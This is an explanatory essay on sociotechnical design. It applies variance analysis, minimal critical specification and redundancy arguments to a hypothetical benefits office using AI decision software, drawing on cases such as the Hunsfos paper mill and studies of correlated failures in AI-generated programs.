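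Users still have to understand what the technology could do. Westrup's *Constituting Users in Requirements Techniques* describes UTOPIA, a Scandinavian project of the early 1980s in which graphics workers could not follow conventional technical descriptions. The designers therefore built mock-ups of computers and printers out of cardboard, with drawings for screens. Mock-ups help less with software that makes decisions, because users cannot see the software's mistakes until it processes real cases. Caseworkers, for example, would learn more from running a prototype on last year's claims.

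The objection about power is harder to answer. Some critics argue that ETHICS treats the problem as poor communication between designers and users and neglects the unequal power between staff and managers. Mumford's rules give a junior clerk's views the same weight in meetings as a senior manager's, and she thought a design group would gain power by reaching agreement. Westrup finds this too optimistic and points out that whoever decided who counts as a "user" has already exercised power. The rules also cover only the meetings, and a manager still decides on the clerk's promotion afterwards. At Rolls-Royce, a trade union official chaired the meeting of all the clerks, which gave them some protection that did not come from the method.

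Managers have made the opposite complaint, that ETHICS takes away their right to manage. It does not, since Hawgood and colleagues leave the final decision with management or a steering group to which management has delegated it. But this means that much of the critics' point about power is right, because staff can have a real say under ETHICS only if managers are prepared to lose some arguments. Mumford herself, in *The story of socio-technical design* (2006), thought a democratic approach would be difficult where the parties were hostile to each other or unwilling to cooperate.

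### Quenda-bot

Engineers can start a project believing that they don't need to consider who should take part. Davis and colleagues describe this happening with Quenda-bot, the Australian screw-driving robot, which researchers began developing in 2021. The team had previously built fully autonomous robots, which worked for people but not with them, and at first it worked only on the technical side. The robot could use a building's digital design data to find the place for each screw, but it could not find its way around a dangerous construction site unsupervised, so it would be useful only as part of a team with people.

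The project leaders brought in sociotechnical researchers, and the group redesigned the work for a human-robot team. That team could drive 300-millimetre screws faster and more accurately than experienced workers. No construction workers took part in the design. The developers did talk to other people in the industry, but the project was short, and robots were a sensitive subject in such a heavily unionised field.

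The result counts against van Beinum's strong claim, at least for speed and accuracy, because the robot performed well even though its future users took no part in the design. It does not show whether the human half of the job is tolerable or whether a crew would accept the robot on an ordinary site. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that workers could have contributed valuable knowledge about the physical demands of site work. Workers should also have been included because the subject was sensitive, and a union that objects to a robot will still object once it is built.

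### Where to draw the boundaries

Organisations usually group work by technology, territory or time. A benefits office might have a scanning unit, a team for each district and an evening shift. Under Cherns's boundary location principle, boundaries should fall at natural breaks in the work and should not stop people from sharing what they know.

One way to find a natural break is to look for where the material or information changes state. Hawgood and colleagues give the example of a purchasing department. Preparing accounts data, entering it into the computer and correcting the errors form one set of tasks. Matching the accounts with records of goods received and investigating any discrepancies form another. Each work group should get at least one complete set.

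A boundary that cuts through a set separates people from the results of their work. Suppose the scanning unit sends blurred copies of rent letters to the caseworkers, who reject the claims for lack of evidence, and an appeals team later reverses the decisions. The appeals team knows something is wrong, but the scanners, who could fix it in a minute, never hear of it. If the same group scanned the letters and decided the claims, it would notice the blurred copies within a day. No arrangement avoids this problem entirely. District teams learn about local landlords but see few claims of any unusual type, which is another reason for them to compare their decisions regularly.

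The project also needs an outer boundary, which can be hard to find. When Davis and colleagues helped organisations plan hybrid working, the list of stakeholders grew to include employees' families, private landlords, home insurers and transport providers. One financial firm redesigned its head office partly to keep staff coming into town, because local businesses depended on them. A team cannot redesign all of this, but it can put whatever it has the power to change inside the boundary and treat the rest as environment, while still asking who in that environment might be harmed.

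### De Sitter's order of design

The Dutch sociotechnical theorist Ulbo de Sitter proposed a sequence for these decisions, which Grote, Waefler and colleagues set out in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*. Designers begin with the *production structure*, the way the organisation groups its work in relation to the flow of orders. Working from the top down, they separate different kinds of order into parallel flows, divide long flows into segments, and form self-managing teams to run them.

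Designers next set up the *control structure*, the arrangement of control loops in which somebody compares results with a target and makes corrections. They build it from the bottom up, giving each team every loop it can handle and passing only the remainder to higher levels. They design information systems and process technology last.

De Sitter's example is a firm that makes tables and chairs, which can either have selling, design and manufacturing departments that each handle both products, or run tables and chairs as two independent flows. If the departments are shared, a late order for chairs may disrupt the tables too, and somebody above the departments has to reschedule both, whereas people in a separate chair flow can deal with the delay themselves. The production structure therefore limits how much control teams can be given, and nobody can tell what information a team needs until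 they know what it controls.

The benefits office might treat straightforward claims from employees as one flow and claims from self-employed people with irregular incomes as another. The team for each flow would check its own decisions and manage its own backlog, while the office as a whole would keep control of the standard of proof. The office would specify its software only after settling these responsibilities.

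Most organisations choose the technology first and fit the organisation around it. Grote and colleagues report the common criticism that sociotechnical projects do the same, despite promising joint optimisation. De Sitter's order corrects this, but following it rigidly would be the opposite mistake, because the best way to organise people can depend on what the equipment does well, as it did with the carton-folding machine. Designers should therefore go back to the flows once they know what technology is available. An office that has to buy a finished product can still sketch its flows and control loops first, and reject any product that would force all claims into a single queue.

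Grote and colleagues also report the criticism that if the designers have settled on self-managing teams in advance, staff who take part in the design are not free to choose anything else. In that case, the Rolls-Royce clerks who wanted routine work would have had no way to get it.

### Whether the vendor is inside the boundary

According to Mumford, firms in the 1970s designed their computer systems mostly in-house, so designers and users had the same employer and could sit in the same group. Today a benefits office might buy its decision software from a vendor that built it on another company's general-purpose model. Westrup notes that developers who make a product for the open market have no actual users to consult until they release it.

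There is a good case for putting the vendor inside the boundary. A software update can change overnight how the office decides claims, and only the software's developers can correct some errors. But the office cannot redesign the vendor's organisation, and the vendor has other customers who may want something different. Calling the vendor part of the system could also encourage the office to rely on cooperation that no contract requires.

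Whether a supplier falls inside the boundary depends on what it does. Vendor staff who configure the software for this office, and adjust it when caseworkers report problems, are doing part of the office's work and belong in the design group. The developer of a general-purpose model, which may not know the office exists, is part of the environment. The office should manage that boundary as carefully as a mine manages its supply of timber. It needs advance notice of changes to the model, a chance to test each new version on old claims, the right to postpone an update, and a way to report errors to someone who can correct them. Digital built a reporting channel into XSEL, so that salespeople could send comments to the designers while using the program.

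## Finding what goes wrong and correcting it near its source

Once a project has a team and a boundary, the team can study how the work inside the boundary goes wrong. Sociotechnical designers call this *variance analysis*. They list the ways a process departs from its expected state, trace how one departure leads to another, and work out who could correct each one soonest. The method developed in a Norwegian paper mill in the 1960s and is still in use. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* (Waterson, Robertson and colleagues, 2015) includes it in a survey of methods for studying workplace safety and cites examples from manufacturing and health care.

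### The Hunsfos paper mill

One of the four main experiments of the Norwegian Industrial Democracy project took place at the Hunsfos mill in the far south of Norway. *Socio-technical approach to problems of process control* (Engelstad, 1969) describes the mill's chemical pulp department, where Engelstad supervised the research. Operators there boiled wood chips in acid to free the fibres, screened out splinters and dirt, and bleached the pulp from fir and hardwood.

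Timber varies a lot depending on how it grew and how it was stored, and fir contains a sticky resin that clogged the screens. If the pulp department failed to deal with some of these variations, the papermakers at the next stage could only downgrade the paper and sell it for less. This was one of the main reasons the researchers chose to work in that department.

The researchers and the mill's own technologists made a matrix showing how the state of the material at one stage affected later stages. They wanted to know where each variance arose and where someone later in the process could notice it, report it or act on it. They also interviewed employees at every level and went through old production records.

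In one case, the mill was sending useful information to the wrong people. About an hour after screening of a new batch began, laboratory workers prepared test sheets showing how clean the pulp was. The screener knew how to read these sheets and could have corrected the process while the batch was still running. But the laboratory sent them to the foreman, who was often away from his office, and to supervisors in other departments.

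Engelstad lists what a process needs to regulate itself: a standard for the output, a way to measure departures from it, someone or something to work out the right response, and someone or something to carry it out. Advance warning of unusual inputs also helps. To control the cleanliness of the pulp, the mill had everything except a quick way to get the measurements to the screener. Resin in the pulp was too difficult or expensive to measure regularly, so sending measurements faster would have made no difference.

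Trist traces a nine-step method of analysis to this mill. In slightly simplified form, the analysts should:

1. Survey the whole department, both its technology and its people.
2. Identify the unit operations, whether people or machines perform them.
3. Find the key variances and how they affect one another.
4. Draw up a table of how far workers, supervisors and managers control each key variance, and note which variances enter from outside or pass to other departments.
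5. Ask these people how they see their roles, what else they could do and what prevents them.
6. Examine maintenance and other support services.
7. Examine the suppliers of the department's inputs and the users of its output.
8. Consider how company policies and plans affect the department.
9. Return to any earlier step when necessary, and finish with proposals for redesign.

Analysts who used only the table of control would miss causes outside the department. At Hunsfos, for example, management wanted a reputation for quality, but the production bonus depended on how many batches the operators made, and improving the test sheets would not have changed that incentive. The paper machines were usually the bottleneck, so better pulp mattered more than extra batches.

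Accounts differ on who did the analysis. Trist credits an "action group" of workers, technicians and supervisors. In Engelstad's account, researchers and technologists built the matrix, and a committee that included an operator later took over the project. Operators should help from the beginning, because they know about faults that no technologist has recorded. A boilerman at Hunsfos had discovered long before that one of the four boilers was particularly good for a certain kind of wood. He kept this to himself, and the researchers learned of his discovery only after finding the same pattern in the records.

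### A variance matrix for a claims office

The same method can be applied to the benefits office. Suppose that it receives 10,000 claims a month for help with rent and has 200 caseworkers. Each claim changes state five times:

- Intake staff turn the application and its documents into a digital file.
- Software reads the file and extracts facts such as income and rent.
- The software applies the rules to these facts and proposes a decision.
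- A caseworker accepts or changes the proposal.
- The office pays the claimant or sends a refusal.

Claimants who disagree with a decision can appeal to a separate team.

To build a matrix, the project team lists the variances roughly in the order they arise and uses that list for both the rows and the columns. The team puts a cross wherever the variance in the column directly causes the variance in the row.

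| Variance | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A required document is missing | | | | |
| B. The software misreads a figure | | | | |
| C. The software proposes the wrong decision | × | × | | |
| D. The caseworker makes the wrong decision | | | × | |
| E. The claimant receives the money late | × | | | × |

Column A has two crosses because a missing document does harm in two ways. The software proposes a refusal for lack of evidence, and even if the caseworker notices, the claimant has to wait while the office obtains the document. Row C has two crosses because a wrong proposal can come from a missing document or a misread figure. A faulty rule in the software can also cause one, so better documents and better reading will not prevent every wrong proposal.

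A full matrix would be much larger, and its crosses would tend to form clusters. Engelstad used such clusters to decide which tasks belonged in the same unit. In this example, a missing document leads to a wrong proposal and then to a wrong decision, which is a reason to have the same group handle intake and decisions.

To identify the key variances, the team has to find out how often each one occurs and how much work it causes, which the crosses don't show. Suppose that 400 claims a month arrive without a required document. If intake staff notice, asking the claimant for it takes about 5 minutes, or 33 hours for all 400. If nobody notices until the claimant appeals, staff have to reopen the file, obtain the document, reconsider the claim and write a new decision. At 90 minutes each, that comes to 600 hours, or full-time work for about four people.

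This comparison leaves out the time needed to find the 400 claims, which requires checking all 10,000. Correcting the problem at intake saves 567 hours, or 34,000 minutes, so the check saves time overall if it takes less than 3.4 minutes a claim. The software could do much of the checking. If it flagged 1,000 claims to catch the 400, and a person spent one minute on each, the check would take 17 hours of staff time.

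The comparison also assumes that all 400 claimants appeal. If only 100 did, appeals would take 150 hours, and checking every claim would save staff time only if each check took less than 42 seconds. But the other 300 might then go without money they were entitled to. An office that counted only its own staff time would conclude that the mistake mattered less when fewer claimants appealed. This is a good reason to follow Trist in counting social costs when deciding whether a variance is key.

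### Who notices, who corrects and what they need to know

The team next draws up the table of control, which lists who notices each variance now and who could deal with it sooner.

| Variance | Where it arises | Who notices it now | Who could correct it sooner or more often | What that person needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Missing document | With the claimant | Appeals staff | Intake staff | Which documents each type of claim requires |
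| B. Misread figure | In the software's reading of the file | A caseworker, if the figure looks odd | The same caseworker | What the original document says, displayed beside the figure |
| C. Wrong proposal | In the software's rules, or from A or B | A caseworker who disagrees with it | The caseworker for this claim, the developer for future claims | The reasons for the proposal, and a record of past corrections |
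| D. Wrong decision | At the caseworker's desk | Appeals staff | The caseworker's team | The results of appeals against its decisions |
| E. Late payment | At any stage | The claimant | The team handling the claim | How long each open claim has been waiting |

The last column often needs the most design work. Mumford distinguishes self-managing groups, which have the authority and knowledge to control their own work, from semi-autonomous groups, which may have the authority but lack the means to use it, such as an effective information system. In this office, a caseworker may have full permission to correct mistakes. But if the appeals team never shares the results of appeals, that caseworker can make the same mistake every week without finding out.

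Some entries may show that nobody can correct a variance where it arises. For example, the office cannot control which documents claimants send, but it can change the form that tells them what to send. If half of the missing documents are rent letters, and the form mentions rent letters only in a footnote, moving that instruction to the first page might prevent many of the 400 cases. Cherns's variance control principle puts eliminating variances ahead of controlling them for this reason.

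### The argument for correcting errors near their source

Controlling a variance close to where it arises lets people correct it sooner, which matters because a fault usually becomes more expensive as people do more work on the faulty item, as happens with the missing documents. People close to the work also know things about it that specialists elsewhere do not. If they can see the results of their corrections, they may learn what causes the fault and how to prevent it.

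Each part of this argument depends on a condition that a designer can check. Speed matters only if delay makes the fault more harmful or harder to correct. If misspelt street names do no harm until the office sends its annual letters, one person could correct a year's worth in an afternoon before they go out. Local knowledge is enough only if diagnosing the fault does not require an engineer or a lawyer. People learn from their corrections only if they find out what happened next and have some power over the cause.

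At Hunsfos, operators learned to coordinate across stages as well as to control each one better. The mill began training them in one another's tasks, installed telephones, and set up a place on the shop floor where everyone could see the latest measurements. From January 1966 it also paid them a group bonus for quality. By the official standard, the boilermen had been overcooking the fir pulp and the bleachers had been underbleaching it. Afterwards the boilermen undercooked it and the bleachers overbleached it, and the pulp became cleaner and stronger.

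Boiling and bleaching both remove lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres together, so what is best at one stage depends on what happens at the other. Engelstad concluded that the operators had begun trying to do the best for the department rather than for their own stage. Interviews about who talked to whom before and after the experiment support this. Reported contacts between operators rose from 26 to 44 per shift, while contacts between operators and laboratory technicians stayed the same.

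The quality figures are harder to interpret. The average weekly bonus rose by 45 per cent between the first and second half-years of the experiment, then settled at 24 per cent above its starting level after managers turned their attention to other problems. But the first half-year is a poor baseline because the mill was receiving unusually bad timber. Several changes also happened together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from quicker feedback and how much from the new bonus.

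When Engelstad presented these results at a conference, an audience member asked about the Hawthorne effect, an improvement in performance caused by researchers' attention to workers. Engelstad replied that his team had done nothing to avoid it, and that it was a good effect they should try to make permanent. That is a reasonable aim for somebody running a mill, but it leaves open whether the same redesign would work without researchers present.

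### Machine operators who deal with their own faults

Automated machinery allows a closer test, because researchers can measure how long a machine stands idle. Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, compared two ways of staffing computer-controlled assembly machines. Under "specialist control", the more common arrangement, operators ran and watched the machines, and specialists such as engineers handled any problems. Under "operator control", operators dealt with most problems themselves.

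The researchers followed operators whose jobs changed from specialist to operator control. The machines then spent less time idle, especially those with the most variances. The operators also found the work itself more satisfying and felt under less pressure, although they had more to do. Waiting for an engineer while production falls behind can be stressful, which may help explain why they felt less pressure despite the extra responsibility.

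Downtime may have fallen because operators respond faster when they are already beside the machine, or because they learn what causes the faults and prevent some of them. Counting and timing the stops can distinguish these explanations, because total downtime is the number of stops multiplied by their average length. Suppose a machine stops 10 times a shift for 12 minutes each, losing 120 minutes. If operators halve the length of each stop by responding faster, the machine loses 60 minutes. If they then learn to prevent half of the stops, it loses 30.

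Wall, Jackson and Davids (1992), in *Operator work design and robotics system performance*, studied a robotics line where a new payment system had led operators to take more responsibility for faults. They compared 101 shifts before the change with 127 shifts after it. The line's running time improved progressively, at first because each stop was shorter and later also because operators prevented faults.

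The new payment system might have made the operators work harder at everything, which could explain why they responded faster straight away. Extra effort is a less natural explanation for the later gains, which came from prevention, as one would expect if operators needed time to learn. But without a similar line that received the new pay and kept its specialists, it is impossible to rule out a contribution from pay.

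Other evidence also points to learning. Downtime fell when operators of computer-controlled machine tools were trained in basic maintenance and fault correction, and a detailed analysis of the stops suggested that this was because operators prevented faults rather than because faults were dealt with faster. If the whole benefit came from saving the engineer's walk to the machine, a firm could get it by moving engineers closer to the machines, but if it comes from what operators learn, engineers should spend more of their time teaching.

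Giving people more responsibility may achieve little if they lack the information to act on it. In one workplace, operators of complex machinery had taken on more responsibility for faults, but performance had not improved as expected. After they began to receive prompt, specific feedback about faults they could correct themselves, they called out engineers less and less often, and the machines were in use more of the time. Their reported motivation did not change, but they shared more knowledge, so they probably improved by knowing more rather than by trying harder.

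These results do not show that every group should handle all its own faults. Wall, Cordery and Clegg (2002), in *Empowerment, Performance, and Operational Uncertainty*, questioned the belief that giving workers more power improves performance everywhere. The larger gains on high-variance machines in 1990 suggest one limit, since operators have little to learn from a machine that rarely goes wrong. In the benefits office, caseworkers would probably gain more from handling errors in claims from self-employed people with irregular incomes than in those from people on a fixed salary.

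### Errors that people near the source cannot see

Some errors look normal at the point where they arise. If the software reads a weekly rent of £150 as a monthly rent, a caseworker who sees only the figure has no reason to question it, because £150 is an ordinary number. Displaying the original letter beside the figure would help, as would an automatic comparison with rents for similar homes, which would show that this one was surprisingly low.

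Wrong refusals are worse, because the office may never see evidence of them. If a claimant does not appeal, the closed file looks just like a correct refusal. If the office judged its accuracy by successful appeals, it would miss all such cases. Instead, experienced staff could reconsider a random sample of refusals each month and send the results to the teams that made the decisions. This is slower than correcting errors at the source, but it gives those teams information about their work that they would otherwise never receive.

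Other faults become visible only across many cases. Suppose the software misreads one large employer's payslips in 40 claims a month. With 200 caseworkers, each will see such a claim about once every five months. Even if every caseworker corrects the figure, none is likely to recognise a pattern. An analyst who could see all the corrections together might recognise it within a week or two.

Hunsfos had the same difficulty. Quality varied so much from batch to batch that operators struggled to see long-term trends, and the mill rarely used statistics to set its control limits. It took an analysis of the records to show everyone else what the secretive boilerman had worked out by himself. Somebody has to collect information on such faults centrally, even if the people doing the work make the corrections. In the office, the analyst should tell the caseworkers about the payslips as soon as the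 pattern is clear, so that they can check any that arrive before the developer has fixed the software.

A more basic limit of variance analysis is that people need to agree on the expected state before they can identify a departure from it. Misreading a rent figure is plainly an error, but when two experienced caseworkers disagree about whether two flatmates are a couple, it may be unclear which of them has departed from the standard. Trist acknowledged that the nine steps were originally designed for continuous-process industries and that offices had needed a variant.

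*Sociotechnical Systems Design for the "Digital Coal Mines"* (Austrom and Ordowich, 2018) describes a different approach for non-routine work, proposed by the American researcher Calvin Pava. Pava analysed *deliberations*, in which people with different views and interests work through a question together. For the flatmates, a designer following Pava would ask who should take part in the discussion and what they need to know, instead of looking for the step where an error entered. The office could use variance analysis for rents and payslips and reserve Pava's approach for questions of judgement.

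### Who interprets and corrects the output of AI

Software that learns from data makes it harder to find the source of an error, because even its developers may not know why it produced a particular result. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) examines how two manufacturers dealt with this in *predictive maintenance*, which uses sensor data to predict when equipment will need repair.

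A chassis division of about 1,500 people at a German car manufacturer was introducing software that warned plant operators when sensor readings crossed certain thresholds. The operator who received a warning had to inspect the equipment and decide whether it needed attention. In early tests, many warnings were false alarms. Inspections took so much time that operators often saved up the warnings and dealt with the most urgent first. There was also a danger that they would stop trusting the system.

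When a warning proved false, or a machine broke down without one, somebody had to consider whether to change the thresholds. Managers discussed letting only a few "key users" change them, because they feared that other employees would adjust the software to give themselves less maintenance work. The plant operators worried that key users would know too little about the individual machines, and others feared that key users would have too much to do.

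Herrmann describes an alternative in which the people who run and maintain the equipment can make a provisional change immediately. A team of experienced operators, foremen and workshop specialists then decides whether to make it permanent, if necessary by checking how it would have worked in past cases. Herrmann prefers this arrangement because it uses more of the operators' experience, but he concedes that managers might find these informal decisions hard to follow. His evidence is four long interviews and company documents from a project that was still being set up. It is good evidence of what worried people, but not of which arrangement would lead to fewer breakdowns.

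The second company made pumps, installed them for customers and then monitored them. It used software with fixed rules to detect known problems, and machine learning to detect unusual readings that no rule covered. An unusual reading could mean a serious fault or just a rare but harmless event. Service technicians, who understood the pumps, and data analysts, who understood the software, worked out together which it was. The analysts also met the software's developers every week.

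Once the group understood an unusual reading, it took any steps needed to protect the customer's pump. It then added a rule to the conventional software so that the same problem would trigger a warning with a reason anyone could look up. Although the machine-learning system had already detected the problem, adding the rule turned one puzzling result into knowledge the company could reuse, and it left the staff feeling in control of the system.

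The two cases suggest how the benefits office could divide up corrections. A caseworker should be able to correct a misread payslip at once, because a claimant is waiting and the correction affects only that claim. A change to how the software treats all payslips could cause new errors elsewhere, so a small group of caseworkers and analysts should first try it on old claims. Herrmann recommends watching for corrections that people make too often, as a sign that somebody should reconfigure the AI. To do this, the office would need to record each correction and its reason in a form that the analyst can count.

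The pump manufacturer had its developers close at hand, but if the benefits office buys its software from a distant vendor, it may wait months for a repair, even with a good channel for reporting errors. In the meantime, like the pump company, it can add a simple rule of its own. A caseworker could read every payslip from the affected employer, which would take 2 hours a month for 40 claims at perhaps 3 minutes each.

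Such a rule controls the effect of the fault but does not fix its cause. When the vendor sends a repaired version, the office should run the old payslips through it and remove the rule if the software now reads them correctly. Otherwise these temporary rules will accumulate, and caseworkers will keep checking payslips long after everyone has forgotten the reason.

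## Deciding how much to specify and how much spare capability to build in

Offices accumulate rules in other ways besides temporary checks. Managers add a rule after a mistake, lawyers add one after a complaint, and software designers add many more by choosing which buttons a caseworker can press. Whoever designs the work has to decide which rules the office needs, and make sure people have the skill and time to handle whatever those rules don't cover.

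### What makes a requirement critical

The principle of minimal critical specification, specifying only what is essential, came from Herbst, one of the researchers on the Tavistock mining studies. Ravn (2019), in *Minimal critical specification and collective organisational redesign*, quotes Herbst's definition, in which the designer looks for the smallest set of conditions that lets a production unit maintain and adjust itself. Ideally, nobody outside the unit supervises its internal work, nobody inside it has the job of coordinating the others, and managers concentrate on supporting the unit and dealing with its surroundings.

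By this definition, a requirement is critical if, without it, the unit would stop working or could no longer correct itself. A claims team needs to know which claims belong to it and to see the results of appeals, but it does not need a rule about who opens the post.

Herbst's definition depends only on whether the unit can keep going. A claims team could run smoothly for years while rejecting claims that the team in the next district would pay. In an office that makes decisions about outsiders, a requirement should also count as critical if leaving it out would harm them.

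Cherns wanted designers to keep options open, according to STS Roundtable. Ravn notes that project planners usually do the opposite, specifying as much as they can to stay in control. An unnecessary rule stays in force after the circumstances that made it sensible have changed. It also stops people from trying other methods and finding a better one.

Ravn describes a Norwegian yard that builds processing plants for offshore oil and gas platforms. Installers wasted time searching through piles of parts, and the warehouse could take 48 hours to respond to an order. Researchers and company staff drafted a general scheme in which the warehouse would pack everything for one job as a kit, and transport would follow a fixed timetable. They then brought together 25 people, including the researchers and members of every department involved. Each department worked out the details of its own part and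 checked them with the departments before and after it.

Eleven months later, the warehouse was handling orders in two hours on average, and all the departments reported smoother work. But productivity, the main objective, had not risen enough. Staff also wanted stronger planning for holidays and busy periods, which suggests that the scheme had left too much open. No single department can prevent the warehouse, the crane and the installers from all being short of people in the same week. The evidence comes mostly from the participants' own assessments, and Ravn had no comparison yard, so the case shows that the approach is workable but not that it works better than a detailed plan.

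### Testing a proposed rule

For each proposed rule, a designer can ask what would break without it, who could decide the matter later, and what that person would need to know. In the claims office, the answers might look like this:

| Proposed rule | What breaks without it | Who could decide later, and with what information | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teams accept the same proof of rent | Identical claims get different results | No single team, because none sees the others' decisions | Fix it, but let any team propose a change |
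| Caseworkers telephone landlords before writing to them | Nothing | The caseworker, who knows which landlords answer | Leave it out |
| Teams handle claims in order of arrival | Some claimants could wait for months | The team, if it can see waiting times and eviction dates | Fix a maximum wait and leave the order to the team |
| Caseworkers record why they changed the software's proposal | The analyst cannot spot recurring faults | Nobody, because people forget their reasons | Fix it |
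| The software refers a claim to a senior caseworker if it is less than 90% confident | Senior staff get too many claims or too few | A manager, after seeing a month of results | Set a provisional figure and a date for reviewing it |

Handling claims in order of arrival protects people from being forgotten, but it would also make a tenant who faces eviction on Friday wait behind someone with no urgent need. Setting a maximum wait gives the same protection and lets the team judge which claims to handle first.

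The office has to require reasons to be recorded from the first day, even though this looks like minor paperwork, because nobody can recover the information afterwards. The designers know least about the 90 per cent threshold before launch, so it is better to settle it later.

As with permission to telephone landlords, leaving a matter open is pointless if nobody has the time or information to decide it.

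### Spare people and spare skills

Trist explains Emery's distinction between two ways to give an organisation spare capability. With *redundancy of parts*, the organisation divides work into narrow jobs, so that each worker is cheap to train and easy to replace. With *redundancy of functions*, each person can do several tasks, and the skills they are not currently using are the spare capability. Cherns's multifunctionality principle calls for redundancy of functions.

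Trist reports that some British mines that combined advanced machinery with specialised jobs in the late 1960s had high absenteeism and widespread disruption to production. The mines sent specialists wherever workers were missing, so teams had little cohesion. Attempts to teach the men several jobs mostly failed.

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, provides a theoretical reason for wanting a range of skills. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby described a game in which one player makes a move, representing a disturbance, and a second player sees it and responds. A table gives the outcome for every pair of moves.

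Suppose there are nine possible disturbances and three possible responses, and that any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. A given outcome can then occur at most once for each response, or three times in all. The nine disturbances must therefore lead to at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 different outcomes, however well the second player plays. If *V* stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the general rule is:

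*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

Under Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, someone who wants the same good result whatever goes wrong needs enough different ways to respond.

One response often works for several disturbances, so a system may need fewer responses than disturbances. Ashby gives the example of a butler who has only whisky, gin and sherry and does not know which of three guests is coming. One drinks sherry or wine, another gin or brandy, and the third red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler can satisfy any of them with just gin and sherry. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for a similar effect, called buffering, by subtracting a constant *K* from the right-hand side of the law's formula. It also says that a popular version of the law, that a controller always needs at least as much variety as its disturbances, is not true in general.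 For example, a bacterium copes with a complicated environment using only two responses, moving about at random more often or less often.

The claims office can therefore teach its staff more responses or reduce the number they need, for instance with a clearer application form. Extra skills are useless to a caseworker who cannot tell what is wrong with a claim, just as they are to the butler if he cannot recognise the guest. Ashby stressed that the law is a fact about tables and does not depend on experiment. It limits what a team with few skills can achieve, but it does not show that a team with many skills will do well.

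### Covering four tasks when people are absent

Suppose processing claims involves four tasks: intake, checking incomes, making decisions and arranging payment. Each employee is present with probability 0.9, independently of the others.

| Staff | Calculation | Chance of covering all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Four specialists, one for each task | 0.9⁴ | 65.6% |
| Eight specialists, two for each task | (1 − 0.1²)⁴ | 96.1% |
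| Four people who can each do every task, of whom any three can do the day's work | 0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 | 94.8% |

Four versatile people do almost as well as eight specialists, but only because three of them can do the day's work, which leaves a quarter of the team's time spare when everyone is present. If the work needs all four, their versatility adds nothing, and the chance of covering the work falls back to 65.6 per cent. Managers who train everyone in several tasks and then cut staff until nobody has a free hour have paid for flexibility they cannot use. An office that needs four people each day could instead employ six versatile ones, who would cover the work 98.4 per cent of the time, and it would pay two fewer salaries than with eight specialists.

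Each of the four people needs to learn only two of the tasks. Suppose the first can do intake and incomes, the second incomes and decisions, the third decisions and payments, and the fourth payments and intake. If the first is absent, the fourth takes over intake and passes some payments to the third, who passes some decisions to the second. Each of them does a third more work than usual, and all four tasks get done. This works whoever is absent, so the team still achieves 94.8 per cent with half as much training. It is useful where, as Trist says of some groups, the skills are too complex for everybody to learn them all. Some tasks should also stay separate, so that a caseworker who refused a claim, for example, does not decide the appeal.

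All these figures depend on people being absent independently, which is unlikely because flu, snow and school holidays can keep several people away at once. If everyone were absent on the same days, every arrangement in the table would cover the work 90 per cent of the time. The four specialists would cover it more often than the table shows, and the spare people and skills would not improve coverage.

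Versatile people can also spread a mistake. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner on which several engines failed during one flight. The same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on all three engines without the rings that stop leaks.

### Why copies of software fail together

Independence is even less likely with software. Suppose the office's program proposes the wrong decision on 10 per cent of claims, so the office buys a second program with the same error rate to check it. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1 per cent of claims. But if the second program is an identical copy, both will be wrong on the same 10 per cent, and the check will find none of the errors. A copy is useful if a computer breaks down, but not if the fault is in the program.

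Downer gives the example of the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up on its first flight in 1996. Its guidance computer produced a number too large for the system to handle, shut down and passed control to an identical backup. The backup failed in the same way a few milliseconds later.

Engineers try to avoid this by using programs written by different teams, but Downer reports that this helps less than the multiplication suggests. AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program, so researchers have recently tested the idea again. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 AI-written programs on a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped. Groups of three programs that followed the majority averaged 131 failures, compared with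 387 for single programs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve AI models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of that gain.

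The same problem affects judgements. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which the errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of about 0.68. By a standard formula, ten such agents are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters.

Buying the second program from another company may not solve the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. Some of this correlation may come from the questions themselves. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that two models can agree more than chance predicts because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. This matters less to the claims office than to someone asking whether the models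 influenced each other or learned from the same data, because a second program that struggles with the same claims is a poor check whatever the reason. The office can test for this by running both programs on old claims and counting how many of the first program's errors the second one catches.

### Strict procedures and unforeseen situations

The main objection to minimal specification is that dangerous work needs strict procedures. People under pressure forget steps, and colleagues need to be able to predict each other's actions. Many procedures were also written after an accident, and without them newcomers would have to learn its lesson again. For example, nobody would benefit from letting mechanics choose whether to put the sealing rings back on an oil line.

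Minimal critical specification allows for all of this, because a lot may be essential in dangerous work. The disagreement is about situations that procedure writers did not foresee. In 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines over the Indian Ocean. According to Downer, the industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. But the aircraft had flown into volcanic ash, and the engines restarted only after it descended out of the cloud.

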